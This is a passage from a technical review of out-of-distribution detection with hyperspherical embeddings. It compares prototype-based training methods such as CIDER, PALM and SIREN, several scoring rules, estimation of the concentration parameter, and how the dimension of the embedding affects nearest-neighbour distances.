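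The prototypes are moving averages, not adjustable weights, but the loss can still train the network because each prototype includes the latest embeddings. When the network moves those embeddings, the prototype moves too. On CIFAR-100, Ming and colleagues got the best results with α = 0.5. Each batch holds 1,024 altered copies of 512 images, or about ten copies per class, so each prototype is updated about ten times per batch. At α = 0.5, ten updates leave only about 0.1% of the old prototype, so the average consists almost entirely of embeddings from the current batch.

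Ming and colleagues also tried learning the prototypes directly by gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was about five points worse than with moving averages, and the results varied more between runs.

### Does dispersion help detection?

Ming and colleagues tested the two losses by training a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with one or both. The table shows AUROC on five OOD datasets and accuracy on the known classes, all in per cent. Places365 and LSUN contain photographs of scenes, iSUN contains natural images, and SVHN contains house numbers.

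| Loss | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | SVHN | Average AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 79.63 | 85.75 | 84.45 | 87.21 | 91.33 | 85.67 | 75.19 |
| Dispersion only | 54.76 | 69.81 | 54.99 | 44.26 | 46.48 | 54.06 | 2.03 |
| Both | 73.43 | 96.33 | 82.98 | 90.42 | 95.16 | 87.67 | 75.35 |

Training with dispersion alone gives an accuracy of 2.03%, barely better than guessing among 100 classes, because it spreads the prototypes apart without requiring images to lie near their own class's prototype. Adding dispersion to the compactness loss leaves accuracy almost unchanged and raises average AUROC by two points, which Ming and colleagues take as evidence that dispersion is key to OOD detection.

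The individual results show that dispersion can help a great deal on some OOD data, but not that it helps in general. Results on LSUN improved by 10.6 points, while those on Places365 got worse by 6.2. The average over the four datasets other than LSUN fell slightly, from 85.7% to 85.5%. AUROC also varies between training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points on Places365 over three runs of the full method.

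Ming and colleagues also measured angles on the CIFAR-10 test set. In the table below, separability is how much closer ID images are to their nearest prototype than OOD images are, averaged over five OOD datasets.

| Training loss | Average angle between prototypes | Average angle from an embedding to its own prototype | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.17° | 24.53° | 12.04° |
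| Supervised contrastive | 75.50° | 22.08° | 29.86° |
| CIDER | 87.53° | 21.35° | 42.51° |

Compared with supervised contrastive training, CIDER moved the class prototypes 12° further apart but made the clusters less than 1° tighter. Separability rose by 42%.

Detection improved much less than one would expect from these angles. Under the Mahalanobis score, average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 14.56% with supervised contrastive training to 12.95% with CIDER, but AUROC also fell slightly, from 97.38% to 97.26%. Because CIFAR-10 has ten easily distinguished classes, the contrastive network already rejected most OOD images, and a larger average gap does little to help detect the few that overlap with known classes. CIDER's advantage was clearer on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 with the KNN score fell from 60.22% to 46.89%.

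### CIDER on the OpenOOD benchmark

The OOD datasets in those experiments are mostly far from the training classes. Zhang and colleagues note that this is true of most OOD data in the literature. The near-OOD group in their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, always includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data. In *OODD* (2025), Yang, Zhu and colleagues list CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet as the near group for a network trained on CIFAR-100. The far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places.

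In *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024) report results on this benchmark for CIDER, ordinary classifiers and their own method, PALM. They do not name the measure, but the values are consistent with AUROC in per cent. They also do not say whether they ran the older methods themselves.

| ID data and OOD group | Ordinary classifier, largest softmax probability | Ordinary classifier, KNN score | CIDER | PALM |
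|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.03 | 90.64 | 90.71 | 92.96 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.73 | 92.96 | 94.71 | 98.09 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.27 | 80.18 | 73.10 | 76.89 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.76 | 82.40 | 80.49 | 92.97 |

CIDER does well on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its near-OOD result is about seven points below both ordinary classifiers. Even on far-OOD data, it does slightly worse than a KNN score on an ordinary classifier. Kasarla and colleagues found a similarly low near-OOD AUROC of 75.43% for CIDER on CIFAR-100.

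These results are much less favourable to CIDER than those in the original paper, where its average AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 12.4 points higher than that of the largest softmax probability. The choice of test data probably explains part of the difference, because the OpenOOD groups do not include LSUN, which accounted for the whole average gain from the dispersion loss. The networks may differ too, since OpenOOD supplies ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-100, while Ming and colleagues used the larger ResNet-34.

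### Several prototypes per class

Later methods keep the compactness loss in some form and change the prototypes. PALM gives each class six prototypes and, in each training batch, divides the class's images among them so that no one prototype is assigned all of them. It keeps the five strongest assignments for each image. Training pulls the image toward those five prototypes and uses it to update them. A second loss draws prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

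On CIFAR-100, with the five OOD datasets from CIDER's experiments, Lu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 28.02% for PALM and 40.85% for CIDER. PALM's average over three runs was somewhat worse, at 31.34%, with a standard deviation of 3.88 points, but chance is still unlikely to explain the difference from CIDER. On CIFAR-10, PALM had a slightly higher FPR95 than CIDER (14.96% against 13.01%), so additional prototypes may matter less when there are few classes.

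### Prototypes spread out before training

CIDER spreads its prototypes apart while it trains the network, and it may end with an arrangement that is not the best one. *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two tasks. Its method, DHE, starts with the average embedding of each class and moves these points until every pair is equally far apart, at the largest angle that all pairs can share. It then freezes these points as the prototypes and trains the network to place each image near the prototype of its class, using a loss of the same form as CIDER's compactness loss.

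On CIFAR-100, DHE had an average FPR95 of 43.52%, compared with 48.89% for CIDER in the same experiments. The difference in AUROC was only 0.4 points. Each pass through the data was also faster, taking 50 seconds instead of 131, because DHE does not update prototypes during training.

Zou and colleagues support the method with a theorem that, for distance-based scores, the rate of wrongly accepted OOD inputs is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between them. This gives a reason to prefer tight, well-separated classes. But the ratio does not depend on the OOD data, so it cannot explain why the same CIDER network accepted 16% of LSUN images and 80% of Places365 images at the same threshold. The theorem is also hard to reconcile with the loss experiment above, where adding dispersion made detection on Places365 worse.

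### Prototype numbers that depend on the class

Six prototypes may be too many for apples and too few for a more varied class. Two methods from 2026 let the number of prototypes differ between classes, but only one changes it during training.

*How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from PALM's losses and adds and removes prototypes during training. Its method, PID, splits a prototype in two if the embeddings assigned to it vary more than twice as much as usual for its class. Later in training, PID removes prototypes that lie too close to another class relative to their distance from the nearest prototype of their own class. On CIFAR-100, the number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, or fewer than two per class. Average FPR95 was 25.27%, against 33.41% for PALM in the same comparison.

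PID's FPR95 of 25.27% depends heavily on the threshold for splitting a prototype, which was set at 2.0 times the usual variation. At 1.9 times, FPR95 rises to 36.70%, and at 2.1 times it rises to 38.56%, both worse than PALM. Anyone using PID on new data would have to find the right threshold without knowing what OOD inputs to expect, so 25.27% is probably an optimistic estimate of its performance.

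Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead choose the number of prototypes for each class once, before training. They run the training images through DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, and fit Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of clusters to each class's features. The number of prototypes for a class is the number of clusters that scores best on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

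When the researchers trained PALM themselves, 55 of its 600 prototypes almost coincided with a prototype of another class, such as leopard with tiger. They therefore adapted the number of prototypes for each class. With these numbers, no such collisions remained, and FPR95 fell from 33.41% to 30.10%. It is less clear that each class needs its own number. When the researchers randomly shuffled the chosen numbers among the classes, FPR95 was 30.81%. The difference of 0.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (1.29 points).

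The table collects the CIFAR-100 results. The last column shows what each paper reports for CIDER on the same five OOD datasets.

| Method | Prototypes | Score | Average FPR95 | CIDER in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | One per class, moving average | KNN | 46.89% | – |
| PALM | Six per class, moving average | Mahalanobis | 28.02% | 40.85% |
| DHE | One per class, frozen before training | KNN | 43.52% | 48.89% |
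| PID | Number changes during training | Mahalanobis | 25.27% | 46.97% |
| Adaptive manifolds | Number set per class before training | Mahalanobis | 30.10% | 46.97% |

CIDER's figure varies by eight points between papers. PALM's varies by five, and the 28.02% in its original paper is lower than the 30.10% of the adaptive method meant to improve on it. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence of which method is better. The large drop from one prototype per class to several is more convincing because it appears in three papers.

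All of these methods use 128 coordinates, so their results do not show how the best arrangement of prototypes depends on the sphere dimension. Their gains also do not extend to every OOD dataset. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and the Mahalanobis score, average AUROC on the five usual OOD datasets was 85.91% for supervised contrastive training, 93.82% for PALM and 93.93% for PID. The gains were smaller on four near-OOD datasets, where the averages were 77.80%, 81.76% and 80.01% respectively. On CIFAR-10, one of those four, supervised contrastive training did best at 73.70%, followed by PALM at 72.28% and PID at 67.71%. One possible reason is that pulling a class into tighter clusters removes details that are unnecessary for the known classes but would help the network recognise a similar unknown one.

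## How is a new input scored?

After training has grouped the classes, the detector computes a score S(z) from the position of a new input's embedding z. The table lists four scoring rules. In each, z has length 1, and a higher score means a more familiar input.

| Score | Formula for S(z) | What it needs after training |
|---|---|---|
| vMF density | max_c Z_d(κ_c) exp(κ_c μ_cᵀz) | A prototype and a concentration for each class |
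| KNN | −‖z − z_(k)‖ | The training embeddings, or a sample of them |
| Mahalanobis | −min_c (z − m_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m_c) | The class means and a covariance matrix |
| Intrinsic likelihood | τ log Σ_j exp(μ_jᵀz / τ) | A prototype for each class and one temperature |

Here z_(k) is the k-th nearest stored embedding, m_c is the average embedding of class c, and Σ in the Mahalanobis row is the covariance matrix that all classes share.

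### Density and nearest neighbours

Du and colleagues designed the vMF density score for SIREN. The score is the largest class density at z, which differs from the largest class probability. Suppose that κ = 10 and that z has a cosine of 0.3 with the horse prototype and 0 with the other two prototypes. The horse class gets a probability of 91% because z is even farther from the other two. But its density at z is only 0.09% of its peak, since z lies 73° from the horse prototype. A detector that used class probability would accept this input with confidence, while one that used the density score would probably reject it.

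The KNN score is related to the density of the stored embeddings, although it assumes no formula for that density. A small patch of radius r on the sphere has an area proportional to r^(d − 1). If k of the n stored embeddings lie within distance r_k of z, the density there is roughly k / (n c r_k^(d − 1)), where c is a constant. A short distance to the k-th neighbour therefore means a high density. Sun and colleagues use this to prove that a threshold on the distance is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that the input is ID. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ID inputs are rare, which is unlikely for unknown animals that resemble known ones.

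A smaller k makes the estimate more local. Sun and colleagues used k = 200 for CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, so the distance spans a large part of a class. SIREN uses k = 10, but the exact value matters little on PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO as OOD data, where its AUROC stayed between 77.38% and 78.23% as k varied from 1 to 200.

### From class densities to one likelihood

The intrinsic likelihood score (INK) comes from Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*. It adds up the contributions of all classes instead of keeping the largest. Suppose that all C classes are equally common and have the same concentration κ = 1/τ. The overall density is then the average of the class densities:

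p(z) = (1/C) Σ_j Z_d(κ) exp(κ μ_jᵀz) = (Z_d(κ)/C) Σ_j exp(μ_jᵀz / τ).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by τ gives

τ log p(z) = τ log(Z_d(κ)/C) + τ log Σ_j exp(μ_jᵀz / τ).

The last term is the INK score. The term before it is the same for every input, so the score ranks inputs in the same order as p(z). If some classes are more common than others, each exponential must be multiplied by its class's share of the data, and the two rankings still match. If the classes differ in κ, as in SIREN, their normalisers also differ and must stay inside the sum.

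If all classes share one κ, the detector does not need to compute the normaliser Z_d(κ) to score an input. How hard Z_d(κ) is to compute therefore matters for scoring only if each class has its own κ.

The sum and the maximum can rank inputs differently. For example, with three prototypes and κ = 10, an input with a cosine of 0.65 to one prototype and 0 to the others has an INK score of 0.650. An input with a cosine of 0.60 to two prototypes and 0 to the third has an INK score of 0.669. The density score ranks the first input higher, but INK ranks the second higher. Unfamiliar objects often fall between known classes, so the sum is not necessarily the better detector, even though it represents the full density.

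The likelihood is also computed under an assumed model, and training does not force the embeddings to follow it. Burapacheep and Li trained on CIFAR with τ = 0.1 but scored with τ = 0.05, a value they chose using ID images corrupted with noise. Their reported score therefore uses a mixture with κ = 20, while training used κ = 10.

The same formula gives the energy score, up to its sign, when applied to an ordinary classifier's raw outputs. Adding the same amount to every output shifts the energy but leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so training does not determine the energy's level. On the sphere, each output is a cosine, so it cannot shift freely. With ImageNet as ID data, average FPR95 on three far-OOD datasets was 38.39% for energy on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 15.27% for INK on a ResNet-50 trained with a vMF loss.

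### An example with three classes

Du and colleagues illustrate SIREN's density score with artificial data on the ordinary sphere (d = 3). The data has three classes, each with κ = 100. Their prototypes are (0, 0, 1), (√3/2, 0, −1/2) and (−√3/2, 0, −1/2), which lie 120° apart on one great circle. The threshold for this example can be worked out by hand.

Let u = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle from an embedding to its own prototype. On the ordinary sphere, equal steps in u cover equal areas, so the share of a class found at u is proportional to its density there, exp(−κu). This makes u almost exactly exponential with rate κ. The only deviation is that u cannot exceed 2, where the density is already negligible. The share of a class that lies farther out than θ is therefore

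exp(−100 (1 − cos θ)).

Setting this to 0.05 gives 1 − cos θ = 0.030, or θ ≈ 14°. A detector that accepts 95% of ID data therefore accepts every input within 14° of a prototype.

| Angle from the nearest prototype | 1 − cos θ | Share of the class farther out | Density | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.015 | 22% | 3.5 | Accept |
| 14° | 0.030 | 5% | 0.80 | Threshold |
| 20° | 0.060 | 0.24% | 0.04 | Reject |

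The three accepted caps cover 4.5% of the sphere, so OOD inputs scattered evenly over it would give an FPR95 of 4.5%. OOD inputs that resemble a known class would give a much higher FPR95.

INK gives practically the same ranking, because the two distant prototypes add almost nothing to the sum. The KNN score also leads to the same decision for both points. With 1,000 stored embeddings per class and k = 10, the tenth neighbour typically lies about 0.03 from the point at 10° and 0.14 from the point at 20°, while the threshold is near 0.06.

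The Mahalanobis score behaves differently because all classes share one covariance matrix. Each cluster is small and round, with a variance of about 0.01 along the surface and almost none perpendicular to it. Across the great circle, all three clusters have a variance of 0.01. Within the plane of the circle, the clusters are oriented differently, so their average variance is only about 0.005. The score therefore accepts points up to about 17° from a prototype across the circle but only about 12° along it, even though the clusters are round. Du and colleagues argue that the vMF score suits the sphere better because it uses the same model as training, and it does suit this example better. But they drew these data from vMF distributions, which real embeddings need not follow.

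The density score also has a weakness when classes differ in κ, because a single threshold rejects a larger share of loose (low-κ) classes than of tight ones. On the ordinary sphere, the share of a class whose density falls below a threshold γ is 2πγ/κ. Suppose two equally common, well-separated classes have κ = 100 and κ = 20. A threshold that rejects 5% of ID data overall then rejects 1.7% of the tight class and 8.3% of the loose one. A separate threshold for each class would remove this imbalance, but SIREN applies one threshold to all classes.

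### SIREN's density score against KNN

The table shows Du and colleagues' results as percentages. The first number in each pair is for MS-COCO as OOD data and the second is for OpenImages.

| Detector and ID data | Training and score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, PASCAL-VOC | Ordinary, KNN | 91.80 / 91.36 | 62.15 / 59.64 |
| | SIREN, vMF density | 75.49 / 78.36 | 76.10 / 71.05 |
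| | SIREN, KNN | 64.77 / 65.99 | 78.23 / 74.93 |
| Deformable DETR, BDD100K | Ordinary, KNN | 64.75 / 61.13 | 80.90 / 79.64 |
| | SIREN, vMF density | 67.54 / 66.31 | 80.06 / 79.77 |
| | SIREN, KNN | 53.97 / 47.28 | 86.56 / 89.00 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | Ordinary, KNN | 52.67 / 53.67 | 87.14 / 84.54 |
| | SIREN, vMF density | 64.68 / 68.53 | 85.36 / 82.78 |
| | SIREN, KNN | 47.45 / 50.38 | 89.67 / 88.80 |

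SIREN with KNN performs best throughout. On PASCAL-VOC with Deformable DETR and MS-COCO, SIREN had an FPR95 of 64.77%, compared with 82.05% for Dismax, the best earlier method. SIREN still accepts almost two thirds of the unknown objects at that threshold. Its advantage is small on Faster R-CNN, where VOS had an FPR95 of 47.53% on MS-COCO, nearly the same as SIREN's.

The density score performs worse than KNN in every comparison. On BDD100K and on Faster R-CNN, it does not outperform KNN on the ordinary detector either, except by 0.1 points in one AUROC. This weakens the paper's argument for a low-dimensional sphere, which is that it makes vMF estimation tractable. SIREN's best results come from the KNN score, which needs no vMF density, so if a small d helps that score, it must be for another reason.

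On PASCAL-VOC with Deformable DETR and MS-COCO, KNN beats the density score by 10.7 points in FPR95 but only 2.1 in AUROC. This is probably because the density score rates unusual members of a class too low. A horse seen from behind may lie far from the horse prototype but close to other horses seen from behind. KNN accepts it, but accepting it with the density score requires a lower threshold. The lower threshold also admits more unknown objects, which affects FPR95 more than AUROC.

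Du and colleagues also tested whether the density score works better with the κ learned in training or with one estimated afterwards from the embeddings. The simplest estimate they give is

κ̂ = R(d − R²) / (1 − R²),

where R is the length of the average embedding of the class. R is close to 1 for a tight class and close to 0 for a scattered one. With MS-COCO as OOD data, the learned values gave an AUROC of 76.10% and the estimated ones 73.03%. With OpenImages, the difference was only 0.8 points.

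They attribute the difference to imprecision in approximating κ, but this is unlikely to be the cause, because for a true κ of 10 at d = 16, R is 0.488 and the formula returns 10.1. It seems more likely that the embeddings do not follow a vMF distribution closely, so the κ that fits their average spread is not the best one for separating ID from OOD objects.

The paper reports a Mahalanobis score only for the ordinary detector's features, not for SIREN's embeddings. A Mahalanobis score on SIREN's embeddings could show whether the assumption of equal spread limits the density score's performance.

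### Scores on image classifiers

Ming and colleagues compared Mahalanobis and KNN scores on hyperspherical embeddings for image classifiers. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100.

| Training and score | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive, Mahalanobis | 31.19 | 77.74 | 79.39 | 80.85 | 66.63 | 67.16 |
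| Supervised contrastive, KNN | 39.23 | 80.74 | 48.99 | 74.99 | 57.15 | 60.22 |
| CIDER, Mahalanobis | 16.68 | 80.34 | 11.07 | 73.82 | 40.06 | 44.39 |
| CIDER, KNN | 23.09 | 79.63 | 16.16 | 71.68 | 43.87 | 46.89 |

KNN is better than Mahalanobis after supervised contrastive training, but slightly worse after CIDER. The reversal would make sense if CIDER's training brings the classes closer to the Gaussian shape that the Mahalanobis score assumes. However, the 2.5-point difference on CIDER is not much larger than the standard deviation between its training runs (2.0 points with KNN), and KNN is better on two of the five datasets. The training loss clearly matters more here than the choice between these two scores.

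Sun and colleagues argue for KNN partly because class features failed a statistical test of normality. With hundreds or thousands of images per class, such a test can pick up deviations too small to affect out-of-distribution detection. Stronger evidence for KNN is that its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 with supervised contrastive training was 11.07%, compared with 16.52% for Mahalanobis.

Burapacheep and Li compare INK with CIDER and with KNN on a contrastively trained network. Average FPR95, in per cent, was as follows.

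| ID data and OOD group | INK | CIDER, KNN | Supervised contrastive, KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, far | 15.27 | 24.24 | 21.87 |
| ImageNet, near (NINCO) | 48.15 | 57.42 | 53.35 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 44.51 | 48.33 | 46.91 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 61.83 | 63.24 | 59.30 |

INK does well on ImageNet, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of its score because the networks were trained with different losses. INK's network uses a vMF loss alone, CIDER adds the dispersion loss, and the third network uses a contrastive loss. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, INK's FPR95 was worse than the 58.84% of an ordinary classifier scored by its largest softmax probability.

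### Which layer does each method score?

A method can score either the feature that enters the projection head or the embedding that leaves it. If it scores the feature, changing d can affect detection only through training.

SIREN applies both of its scoring rules, one based on density and the other on neighbour distances, to the output of the head. At d = 16, this output is a vector of 16 numbers.

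Sun and colleagues instead normalise and score the feature that enters the head. This feature has 512 numbers in their ResNet-18 and 2,048 in their ResNet-50, while the head's output has 128. On the ResNet-50, the feature gave better detection than the head's output on every OOD dataset. They suggest that the feature preserves more information because it is much longer.

CIDER also seems to measure distances on the penultimate layer. Its losses act on the output of the head, but Lu and colleagues cite it among the papers behind the "standard procedure" of using the penultimate layer, which PALM also follows. In CIDER's ResNet-34, that layer outputs 512 numbers whatever the value of d. If so, the detector measures distances in this 512-dimensional space, and the 128 coordinates describe only the sphere used in training.

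Baselines with the same name can also use different layers. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) computes the Mahalanobis score on normalised penultimate features. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) implements one version that uses the penultimate layer and another that combines several layers, with weights learned from slightly altered images in place of OOD data.

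KNN and Mahalanobis scores work on any layer, because they need only stored features or statistics computed from them. The vMF density and INK need prototypes in the same space as z. Burapacheep and Li describe z as the penultimate embedding and treat the prototypes as the weights that connect it to the class outputs, so INK scores inputs in the same space used for training.

Varying d in SIREN therefore changes both the training and the space in which the score measures distance, whereas in CIDER it changes only the training. A KNN score on the trained detector's 256-dimensional feature would have separated the two effects, but the SIREN paper does not report one.

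### Memory and time

The memory and time needed for scoring depend on d, the number of classes C and, for KNN, the number of stored embeddings N. With an exact search and efficient code, each stored number is used in about one multiplication per input, so the count of stored numbers indicates both memory and time. The last two columns assume 20 classes and 50,000 stored embeddings.

| Score | Approximate count | d = 16 | d = 256 |
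|---|---|---|---|
| vMF density or INK | C d | 320 | 5,120 |
| Mahalanobis | C d + d(d + 1)/2 | 456 | 38,016 |
| KNN | N d | 800,000 | 12,800,000 |

Reducing d from 256 to 16 cuts the computation for the density and KNN scores by a factor of 16, and for the Mahalanobis score by a factor of about 83. Replacing KNN with a density score cuts the computation by a factor of N/C = 2,500 at either dimension.

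Burapacheep and Li's timings match this count. With 1.2 million stored ImageNet embeddings, KNN took 336 microseconds per image and INK took 0.27. The ratio is about 1,200, the same as the ratio of embeddings to classes. These times exclude running the network.

Sun and colleagues timed the whole process on ImageNet. An image took 7.04 milliseconds with a softmax score, 10.47 with KNN and 28.31 with Mahalanobis, although Mahalanobis in principle needs far fewer operations than KNN. Mahalanobis was probably slower because their code applied the full matrix separately for each class, which takes about 4.2 billion multiplications, compared with 2.5 billion for KNN. KNN also used Faiss, a library optimised for neighbour search.

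Memory can be a more serious constraint. At four bytes per number, 1.2 million embeddings take about 9.8 gigabytes with 2,048 coordinates each and about 0.6 gigabytes with 128. But storing a random 1% of the full-length embeddings takes 0.1 gigabytes, and it raised average FPR95 only from 38.47% to 39.18%. A detector with 50,000 stored objects needs about 51 megabytes even with 256 coordinates, so saving computing resources is a weak reason to choose d = 16.

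## Why might fewer dimensions make scoring more reliable?

Saving computation is little reason to choose a low-dimensional sphere, so the case for one depends on whether it makes the scores more accurate. Density scores depend on estimates of parameters such as κ, and these estimates may be harder to obtain when d is large. Neighbour scores depend on a clear difference in distance between near and far points, and this difference can shrink as d grows.

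### Estimating κ

Suppose a class has M training embeddings with average r̄. If they come from a vMF distribution, the logarithm of their joint density is

M κ μᵀr̄ + M log Z_d(κ).

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the μ and κ that make this as large as possible. Whatever κ is, the best μ points along r̄, so μᵀr̄ equals the length ‖r̄‖. Setting the derivative with respect to κ to zero then gives

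−Z_d′(κ) / Z_d(κ) = ‖r̄‖.

Let s = d/2 − 1. Apart from a constant, log Z_d(κ) is s log κ − log I_s(κ), so the left side equals I_s′(κ)/I_s(κ) − s/κ. Bessel functions satisfy I_s′(κ) = (s/κ) I_s(κ) + I_{s+1}(κ), so the s/κ terms cancel and leave

I_{d/2}(κ) / I_{d/2−1}(κ) = ‖r̄‖.

The ratio on the left is the average cosine to the prototype under a vMF distribution with concentration κ. The best κ therefore makes this average match the average cosine in the data.

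No exact formula for κ is known, but the ratio can be written as a continued fraction:

1 / (d/κ + 1 / ((d + 2)/κ + …)).

The part after d/κ has the same form as the whole, with d + 2 in place of d. Du and colleagues follow earlier work in replacing that part with ‖r̄‖, which gives κ ≈ d‖r̄‖ / (1 − ‖r̄‖²). Subtracting ‖r̄‖³ from the numerator as a correction gives the estimate that they compared with SIREN's learned κ:

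κ̂ = ‖r̄‖ (d − ‖r̄‖²) / (1 − ‖r̄‖²).

On the ordinary sphere, an average cosine of 0.9 corresponds to κ = 10, and the formula gives 10.4. Sra (2016), in *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning*, calls the formula "remarkably accurate in practice" and recommends two steps of Newton's method for more precision.

### The meaning of κ depends on d

For an average cosine of 0.9, the formula gives a κ of about 72 at d = 16 and about 1,209 at d = 256. A κ of 10 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.49 at d = 16, 0.15 at d = 64 and 0.04 at d = 256. Judging how tight a class is from κ therefore requires knowing d as well.

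SIREN's starting value of κ = 10 describes a fairly loose class on PASCAL-VOC, where d = 16, but an almost uniform one on BDD100K, where d = 64. CIDER's temperature also corresponds to κ = 10, at d = 128, but its CIFAR-10 embeddings ended up about 21° from their prototypes on average, which would require a κ of several hundred. In CIDER's loss, κ controls how strongly training pushes the embeddings but does not describe the resulting clusters.

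*VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem linking κ and d. If θ is the angle from an embedding to its prototype and κ is large, then 2κ(1 − cos θ) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. Its mean is d − 1, so the average of 1 − cos θ is roughly (d − 1)/(2κ). Doubling both d − 1 and κ therefore leaves the average cosine about the same.

The chi-square distribution also becomes narrower relative to its mean as d grows. If the average cosine to the prototype is 0.9, about 95% of a vMF class lies between 17° and 35° from the prototype at d = 16, but between 24° and 28° at d = 256. Peng and colleagues use this narrowing to place artificial outliers just outside the ring each class forms.

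A narrow ring should make detection easier. To accept 95% of this class, a detector must accept everything within about 33° of the prototype at d = 16, but only within about 28° at d = 256. If embeddings followed a vMF distribution with the same average cosine at each d, a larger d would help. The argument for a small d must therefore rest on errors in computing or estimating the density, or on embeddings that do not fit the model.

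### Which errors grow with dimension?

The Bessel functions in the normaliser can become too small or too large for a computer's usual number format. Kim (2021), in *On PyTorch Implementation of Density Estimators for von Mises-Fisher and Its Mixture*, gives the example of I₁₀₀(0.03), which is needed at d = 202. A standard routine returns zero instead of the true value, about 10⁻³⁴¹. Kim notes that an earlier model using this routine became unstable above 50 dimensions. Tight classes cause values that are too large. At d = 256 and κ = 1,209, the Bessel function is about 10⁵²⁰, while the largest number in double precision is about 10³⁰⁸.

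These problems get worse as d grows, but software can solve them. Kim uses an arbitrary-precision library, and a program can also work with logarithms throughout. The formula for κ̂ contains no Bessel functions, which Sra considers a significant advantage in high dimensions.

Sampling error is the other possible problem, because a class with few training objects might give a poor estimate of κ. Kasarapu and Allison (2015), in *Minimum message length estimation of mixtures of multivariate Gaussian and von Mises-Fisher*, drew samples from known vMF distributions and measured how far the estimates were from the true κ. The table shows the average error of Sra's refined estimate as a percentage of the true κ.

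| Sample size | True κ | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 25% | 272% | 3,415% |
| 10 | Equal to d | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.0% | 42% | 915% |
| 100 | Equal to d | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

When κ stays at 10, the error grows with d because the average of ten random directions has a length of about 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, even if the directions are spread evenly over the sphere. At d = 1,000, the formula gives a κ̂ of about 351 for this length. The true value is 10, so the estimate is about 341 too large, which is the error Kasarapu and Allison measured.

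When κ equals d, the average cosine stays near 0.62 and the relative error does not grow with d. Kasarapu and Allison saw no clear pattern when only d changed, which makes sense because the tightness of a class depends on both d and κ. Kim concludes from tests with 10,000 samples that the error in κ grows with dimension, but at κ = 500 the error fell as d rose from 5 to 100, and no error exceeded about 1%.

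Similarly, with 500 embeddings and an average cosine of 0.9, the estimated prototype is off by about 1.2° whether d is 16 or 256, because the total scatter around it is the same. Training makes classes tight, so sampling error is a weak reason to choose a low-dimensional sphere, except perhaps for very rare or scattered classes.

A more serious problem is that a large κ magnifies errors in the model. Suppose an input's cosine to a prototype is 0.05 below the class average of 0.9, and the detector overestimates κ by 10%. The input's density is then too low by a factor of about 1.5 at d = 16, but by a factor of several hundred at d = 256. The error does not change which inputs lie closest to a prototype if all classes share one κ, but when each class has its own, as in SIREN, it can make a single threshold far too strict for some classes and too lenient for others. This is a plausible reason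 to use a small d with SIREN's density score, but it does not apply to the KNN score, which gave SIREN's best results.

### When all distances look alike

The usual argument for using a small d with neighbour scores comes from Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999). They prove that, under broad conditions, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest neighbour as the number of dimensions grows, so the relative contrast (D_max − D_min)/D_min tends to zero. They observed the effect in as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search* (2009) explains that if all points are almost equally far away, there is little reason to prefer one neighbour to another.

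If points are scattered evenly over a unit sphere, the cosine between two random points has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so most pairs are nearly perpendicular and lie about √2 apart. The table gives the typical distance from a new random point to its tenth nearest neighbour among 50,000 stored embeddings scattered this way.

| d | Standard deviation of the cosine | Distance to the tenth neighbour | As a share of √2 |
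|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 49% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 1.07 | 76% |
| 256 | 0.063 | 1.25 | 88% |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 1.36 | 96% |

At d = 16, the tenth neighbour is about half as far away as a typical point. At d = 2,048, it is only 4% closer than a typical point, so small disturbances could easily change which points count as neighbours.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same loss of contrast for Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data once the data are standardised, and concludes that concentration is intrinsic to high-dimensional geometry. But these distributions are synthetic, whereas a trained network arranges its embeddings in clusters, so the conclusion may not apply to OOD detection.

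### A theorem linking dimension to detection

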